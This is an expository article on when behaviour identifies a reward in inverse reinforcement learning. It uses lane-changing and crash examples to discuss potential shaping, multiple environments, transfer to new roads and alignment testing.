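Well-chosen questions speed up learning, but some differences between rewards never show in behaviour, however many questions the learner asks. A theorem about what behaviour reveals holds in a driving simulator as well as in a gridworld if the simulator meets the theorem's assumptions, so the experimenter has to check those assumptions rather than repeat the result. Empirical claims, such as how much a second environment improves the learned reward, still need to be tested in the simulator.

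### Different rewards, same behaviour

Doubling every reward does not change which actions are best. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare this to counting money in cents instead of dollars. They also point out that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. Adding the same constant to every reward also leaves the best actions unchanged, but only if the drive cannot end early. If a crash ends the episode, a bonus for every second makes avoiding a crash more attractive.

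Potential shaping is a less obvious change with the same effect. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a road has two states, the left lane and the right lane, and γ = 0.9. The driver earns 1 for each step they stay in the right lane and loses 0.5 for changing lanes. Let the potential be 0 in the left lane and 10 in the right.

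| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay left | 0 | 0 |
| Left to right | −0.5 | 8.5 |
| Stay right | 1 | 0 |
| Right to left | −0.5 | −10.5 |

The two drivers behave identically, even though the shaped reward seems to describe a different person, who enjoys moving into the right lane but gets nothing from being there. From the left lane, moving right and staying there is worth 8.5 under both rewards, and staying left is worth 0. From the right lane, every plan is worth 10 less under the shaped reward, so the ranking of plans stays the same.

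This works for any potential because the added terms cancel from one step to the next:

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

The driver cannot change the starting state s₀, so the shift affects no decision. But the terms cancel completely only if the drive never ends. After T steps, γᵀΦ(s_T) remains. In the two-lane example, a ten-step clip that ends in the right lane gets an extra 3.5 points, which could change whether someone prefers it to a clip that ends in the left lane. Comparisons of short clips can therefore rule out some shaped rewards that endless demonstrations cannot.

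### What a noisy driver reveals

Noise removes some of the ambiguity, because the frequency of a driver's mistakes shows how much is at stake. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much remains. Their driver maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, which produces Boltzmann-rational choices among the long-run values of the actions. If v(s) is the driver's long-run value in state s, then

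log π(a|s) = β { r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) v(s′) − v(s) }

and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s, a) v(s′)

Unlimited driving data would reveal the policy π but not v. Cao and colleagues prove that v can be any function. Each choice of v gives exactly one reward, and a driver with that reward follows the observed policy. The last two terms are potential shaping with Φ = −v, averaged over the possible next states.

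With n states and k actions, the reward has n × k unknown numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so n numbers remain free. The driving game has 1,531 states and therefore 1,531 free numbers, whatever the number of actions.

A second policy for the same reward can provide the missing information if it comes from a different discount factor or different transition probabilities. Because both policies follow from one reward, the two versions of the formula must agree for every state and action, which gives n × k equations for the 2n unknown values. If the two settings differ enough, only a constant remains undetermined. For the two-lane road, any two different discount factors are enough.

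Cao and colleagues illustrate both results on a random problem with ten states and five actions, in which the learner knows the policies exactly. Given only the policy for γ = 0.95, the learner found rewards that reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but did not match the true reward. When it was also given the policy for γ = 0.25, it recovered the true reward up to a constant from all six random starting points, apart from small numerical errors.

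The two discount factors in that example are far apart. When discount factors are close, the equations are nearly the same, and small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. Two drivers in a simulator with 0.1-second steps would probably both have discount factors near 1. They would also have to share a reward, so it may be easier to observe one person on two different roads.

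Two restrictions can make a single environment sufficient:

- **Rewards that depend only on the state.** If moves have certain outcomes, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when a chain of links connects all the states. Two states are linked if the driver can reach either of them in one step from the same state.
- **A fixed end to the task.** A driver with a known deadline acts differently as it approaches, and these changes can reveal the reward. The learner has to know what the final state is worth, and the possible routes must be varied enough.

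A fixed deadline is of limited use in driving because a driver simulated with model predictive control moves the deadline later after every step. The learner's data therefore never include the behaviour near the end of a plan.

### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh ask how much a learner can discover about an agent's reward if it can design the environments. They assume a perfectly rational agent whose reward depends only on the state. A learner that can make any state lead to any other needs very few environments to find the reward, up to scale and an additive constant.

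The procedure first finds the best and worst states in a knockout tournament, by letting the agent choose between pairs of states. In each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there for certain and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The value of α at which the agent switches shows where the state's reward lies between those of the worst and best states. Each new environment halves the range of possible switching points for every state at once. With 100 states and a precision of 0.01, the procedure takes about 21 environments.

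A car cannot jump between arbitrary states, so no road can work like this. In a more realistic experiment, the learner could only place walls in a 10 by 10 maze. One cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even with the best of 100 single mazes, the estimated reward of at least one cell was off by more than 5. When the learner chose each maze to rule out as many possible rewards as it could, the largest error fell to 0.27 after 25 mazes. The better of two random methods had an error of 0.97 after the same number.

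Most of the improvement therefore came from seeing many mazes, and the rest came from choosing them well. This is an empirical result from 20 simulations, so it could be tested in a driving simulator. The simulator's operator can close lanes, move traffic and change the road surface, and these changes are more like adding walls to a maze than changing how its states connect.

### Using the reward on a different road

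The ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that all rewards consistent with a Boltzmann-rational policy rank policies in the same order in the environment where the learner observed that policy. If the driver is perfectly rational, the rewards consistent with the driver's behaviour agree only on which policies are best.

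That guarantee no longer holds on a new road. In the two-lane example, a learner that has recorded the shaped rewards by state and action would assign a reward of 8.5 to steering right from the left lane. If barriers close the right lane on a new road, steering right leaves the car in the left lane. The true driver would stop trying, since each attempt loses 0.5 points. A car with the learned reward would steer at the barrier forever, because doing so totals 85 points under that reward.

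Rewards that depend on the next state have a further ambiguity, because only their average affects behaviour. Suppose an attempt to change lanes succeeds 80% of the time. A reward of 1 for success and −4 for failure averages zero, so it produces the same driving as no reward. In heavier traffic, where half the attempts fail, it averages −1.5 and discourages lane changes.

A different discount factor causes similar trouble. If the learner observed driving at γ₁ and the car plans with γ₂, the potentials no longer cancel, and each step adds a false reward of

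(γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

The potential can be arbitrarily large, so a small difference in discounting can reverse the behaviour. If the right lane's potential is 100 instead of 10 and γ rises from 0.9 to 0.95, each step that ends in the right lane carries a false penalty of 5. This outweighs the true reward of 1, so the car stays in the left lane.

Skalse and Abate show that these cases reflect a general problem. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the rewards rank all policies identically. If the transition probabilities change at all, some pair of rewards that fit the original behaviour equally well will be at the maximum distance of 1. The same is true if the discount factor changes, unless actions have no effect on what happens next.

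These are worst-case results. The theorems prove that a badly wrong reward fits the data, but not that a learner will choose it. Restricting the candidate rewards can help, and Skalse and Abate discuss rewards that depend only on the state and action. This restriction removes the ambiguity about successes and failures taken alone, but it still allows shaping averaged over the next state, which sent the car into the barrier.

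### Features that one road never separates

A reward defined by weights on seven driving features is much less ambiguous than one that can assign any number to each state and action. But if a feature never varies, its weight has no effect on behaviour, so behaviour cannot reveal that weight.

Larian and colleagues prove a version of this for linear rewards. Suppose some direction in the space of weights is perpendicular to the difference in feature totals between every pair of possible trajectories in an environment. The learner's weights can then be wrong in that direction without changing any comparison. Another environment, where the feature totals do differ in that direction, can expose the error. The result holds even with unlimited, error-free feedback of every type. It extends to Boltzmann-rational people, because their choices also depend only on differences in reward.

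Driving behaviour can't reveal the reward weight on gravel if the road has none, or if every route crosses the same stretch of it. Features that always change together cause a subtler problem. Suppose each extra second in the right lane also brings the car two metres closer to a bus. Behaviour then reveals only the weight on the lane plus twice the weight on closeness. If that sum is 3, the lane and closeness weights could be (3, 0), (1, 1) or (5, −1), although the last would mean the driver dislikes being near the bus.

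A layout can also narrow the possible values of a weight without fixing it. Larian and colleagues compare two small gridworlds that have the same two features, white and grey cells, in different arrangements. Every reward that fits the best behaviour in the first also fits it in the second, but some rewards that fit in the second do not fit in the first. A reward taught in the first layout therefore works in both, while one taught in the second can fail when the learner moves to the first. They also found such differences in a test of 200 random layouts.

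Crashes are the most important example in driving. Suppose braking lowers the reward by 2 units, not braking always causes a crash, and the driver always brakes. The crash weight must then be at least 2, but 3, 30 and 3,000 fit equally well, and observing more of the same driving does not narrow the range.

The difference matters once the risk changes. If the chance of a crash is 1%, a car with a crash weight of 3 has an expected loss of 0.03 from not braking, so it drives on. With a weight of 3,000, the expected loss is 30 and the car brakes.

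Scenes with different risks can narrow the range in the same way as Amin and Singh's gambles. If the driver brakes when the chance of a crash is 10% but not when it is 1%, the crash weight is between 20 and 200. This assumes that the driver judges the risks correctly. People who treat a 5% chance as 11%, as in the yellow-light survey, would seem to have a higher crash weight than they do.

In theory, noise makes the crash weight identifiable even in the original scene, because a Boltzmann-rational driver sometimes fails to brake. But large values are hard to tell apart, as in the two-action problem of Chan and colleagues. With β = 1 and a crash weight of 20, the driver crashes about once in 66 million encounters, so a reward can be mathematically identifiable but impossible to recover in practice.

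Larian and colleagues also tested whether choosing layouts carefully helps a learner infer a better reward. Their program is given the true reward and picks layouts that each add information about it, then picks feedback within those layouts. In each of ten runs, they used the program to teach a learner on 40 gridworlds and measured regret on ten others. Regret on 6 by 6 grids was zero for every type of feedback, and a baseline that drew feedback at random across the layouts did clearly worse.

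With demonstrations, the program used 4.3 layouts on average and the baseline used 5.2, so the number of layouts does not explain the result. However, the experiment changed the choice of layouts and the choice of feedback at the same time, so it does not show which change helped more. The researchers leave continuous environments and people whose behaviour is noisy to future work.

### Which assumptions a road meets

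| Result | Main assumptions | On a road |
|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged | An endless task and one discount factor | Fails for short clips and fixed deadlines |
| A second setting identifies the reward (Cao and colleagues) | A noisy driver whose policy the learner knows in every state | Hard to meet, since a driver visits few of the possible states |
| A few designed environments identify the reward (Amin and Singh) | A perfect driver and complete control over transitions | Not met |
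| One layout can hide a weight (Larian and colleagues) | A linear reward with the same features everywhere | Met by most simulators with hand-written features |

A short list of features rules out most potential shaping, because the shaped reward usually needs features that are not on the list. Some lists let it back in. Suppose speed changes by 0.1 times the acceleration in each step, γ = 0.99, and the potential is 100 times the speed. Shaping then adds

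0.99 × 100 × (speed + 0.1 × acceleration) − 100 × speed = −speed + 9.9 × acceleration

If both speed and acceleration are features, a driver with a weight of 1 on speed behaves the same as one with no weight on speed and 9.9 on acceleration. The experimenter can prevent this by leaving acceleration out or penalising its square instead, and can check any other list of features by asking whether some potential function turns one set of weights into another.

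Cao and colleagues carry out the full calculation for a continuous problem with linear motion and a quadratic reward. They trace the question to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether optimal control reveals the objective behind it. Let s be the car's deviation from its target speed and a the driver's change in speed, so the next deviation is s + a plus random noise. The reward is a weighted sum of s², sa, a², s and a.

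One driver's policy leaves two free numbers, apart from a constant. Potentials proportional to s² and to s show where they come from:

γ(s + a)² − s² = −(1 − γ)s² + 2γsa + γa²
γ(s + a) − s = −(1 − γ)s + γa

Any multiple of either expression can be added to the reward without changing the policy. Observing a second driver with the same reward and a different discount factor rules out both additions. Leaving sa and a out of the list of terms also rules them out, provided the driver's true reward has no such terms, and the weights are then fixed. The published formula has γμ_s + 1 in the term for s, where μ_s is the effect of the present state on the next, but the derivation gives γμ_s − 1. This discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion about discount factors.

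The same model shows why a driving reward usually needs a penalty on the controls. A reward that depends on the state alone fits the policy in this example only if the driver, on average, cancels the whole deviation in one step, but real drivers adjust their speed gradually.

The theorem is relevant to keeping a target speed on a straight road, because the point-mass car's speed follows a linear equation. It doesn't cover merging, because steering involves the sine and cosine of the heading, and the term for closeness to other cars is not usually quadratic.

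### Judging a policy without knowing the reward

Even when the data fit many rewards, a learner can estimate how badly a policy might do under the plausible ones. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested a method for this in both gridworlds and a driving simulator. Like ActiveVaR, the method uses value at risk, which is a high percentile of the policy's losses under sampled rewards, but it calculates this for the whole policy instead of one state at a time. The absolute values of the reward weights must add up to 1, so the loss can't grow without limit. To allow for sampling error, the method reports a loss slightly above the chosen percentile.

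With 1,000 samples, a 95th percentile and 95% confidence, this is the 961st smallest loss. The calculation treats the samples as independent, but successive samples from this kind of sampler resemble one another, so the real confidence is somewhat lower.

In the crash example, the crash weight has an infinite range until the sum of the weights is fixed. It then lies between half of the total and all of it. The learner still can't determine the exact weight, but it can bound the loss.

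The baseline is a worst-case bound based on feature counts. It compares how often each feature occurs in the demonstrations and under the policy, and takes the largest difference. This would be the loss if the whole reward depended on that one feature. Brown and Niekum report that their own bound was tighter and more accurate in both the gridworld and the driving task.

In the driving simulator, the Bayesian method ranked safe and hostile policies correctly from one demonstration. The baseline misranked them because collisions are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hostile policy collides in 3% of steps but otherwise drives like the demonstrator, while a safe policy spends 40% more of its time in another lane. The baseline scores them 0.03 and 0.40 and ranks the hostile one higher. A Bayesian learner also uses the demonstrator's response when a car appeared ahead. A single swerve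 is strong evidence about collisions, even if it takes up little of the drive.

This paper, which includes both gridworld and driving experiments, gives evidence that a learner can draw useful conclusions about driving without identifying the reward. The driving task is derived from Abbeel and Ng's lane game, and the method solves the whole decision problem again for each sampled reward. A continuous car would need an approximate planner at that step, and the planner's errors would affect the bound.

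A related approach tests a finished car instead of learning a reward for it. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) look for the shortest "driver's test" that separates aligned from misaligned agents. An agent counts as aligned if, from every state, its policy's expected return under the person's reward is within ε of the best possible.

A reward can fit the person's behaviour and still fail the check. The zero reward fits any policy, but an agent that follows it may do anything. In the crash example, a weight of exactly 2 fits a driver who always brakes, but braking and crashing score equally for a car with that weight. Brown and colleagues therefore require every policy that is optimal under the agent's reward to be optimal under the person's reward too.

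They prove that an exact test of alignment exists for a rational agent whose reward is linear in the same features as the person's, if the tester can ask about the agent's weights, rewards, long-run values or preferences between trajectories. A test that asks only about actions cannot guarantee exact alignment. They compare several tests of this kind in a range of gridworlds.

The driving test is approximate and runs in a continuous environment, where the tester can only ask the car which of two trajectories it prefers. Such a test can pass a misaligned car or fail an aligned one. Passing a misaligned car is usually more dangerous, so a replication should report the two error rates separately instead of a single accuracy figure. The exact guarantees do not carry over to this setting. The test shows that checking a reward is feasible in driving, but it does not show that behaviour identifies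 the reward.

### Choosing among the rewards that remain

Most learners have to settle on one reward, and the rule they use can matter more than the data. Amin and Singh adapt a rule from Ng and Russell, which picks the reward that makes the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, minus a penalty λ on large rewards. In the crash example, with the cost of braking held at 2, the rule maximises

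(w − 2) − λw

over crash weights of at least 2. If λ is below 1, the answer is the largest weight allowed. If λ is above 1, the answer is 2, which makes the car indifferent to crashing. Amin and Singh saw a similar jump in their mazes, where the learned reward began to collapse to zero once λ reached about 1.

Averaging does not solve the problem, because the answer depends on the upper limit the experimenter sets. If the learner considers all weights from 2 to 100 equally likely, the average is 51. If the limit is 1,000, the average is 501. The learners in the 2026 experiments of Larian and colleagues also use a margin rule, but only after the teacher has chosen layouts that leave little ambiguity.

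A safer choice for driving is to keep the whole range of rewards and avoid policies that do badly under any plausible one, as Brown and Niekum's bound allows. The resulting policy may be too cautious for passengers, because a car that accounts for a crash weight of 3,000 will brake for very small risks.

### Testing several scenes on a road

Larian and colleagues' theorem guarantees that a second scene can help when the first hides a weight. How often ordinary road scenes hide weights, and how much regret this causes, are empirical questions. The evidence on these questions comes from gridworlds and mazes. Neither of the driving papers by Brown and his co-authors is designed to compare one scene with several.

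An experimenter can find hidden weights before collecting any feedback. A program generates many drives in a scene and adds up the features of each. It then divides each feature by its typical range across all the scenes, because otherwise the result would depend on the units, and computes the differences between drives. A singular value decomposition of these differences shows which combinations of features vary and which hardly change. The experimenter should also check whether the best drive changes with the weights, because the speed feature might well vary among possible drives even in the merge where the driver with the longest horizon made the same manoeuvre at all four speed weights.

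The main test would give every learner the same number of answers. One group would get 40 answers from a single scene, and another would get ten from each of four scenes with different traffic, surfaces and crash risks. Repeating the comparison with 80 and 160 answers would show whether errors come from too little data or from a true ambiguity in the reward. If answers from the single scene can't determine a weight, the error in that weight will level off as answers are added, while the error from four scenes keeps falling.

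The experimenter should also measure regret on scenes that neither group has seen, because an error in a weight may not affect behaviour. Some of these scenes should make the hidden feature matter, for example by adding gravel or reducing the chance of a crash from 100% to 1%. The experiment should use many sets of four scenes, drawn at random from a larger pool, so that the result does not depend on one favourable set.
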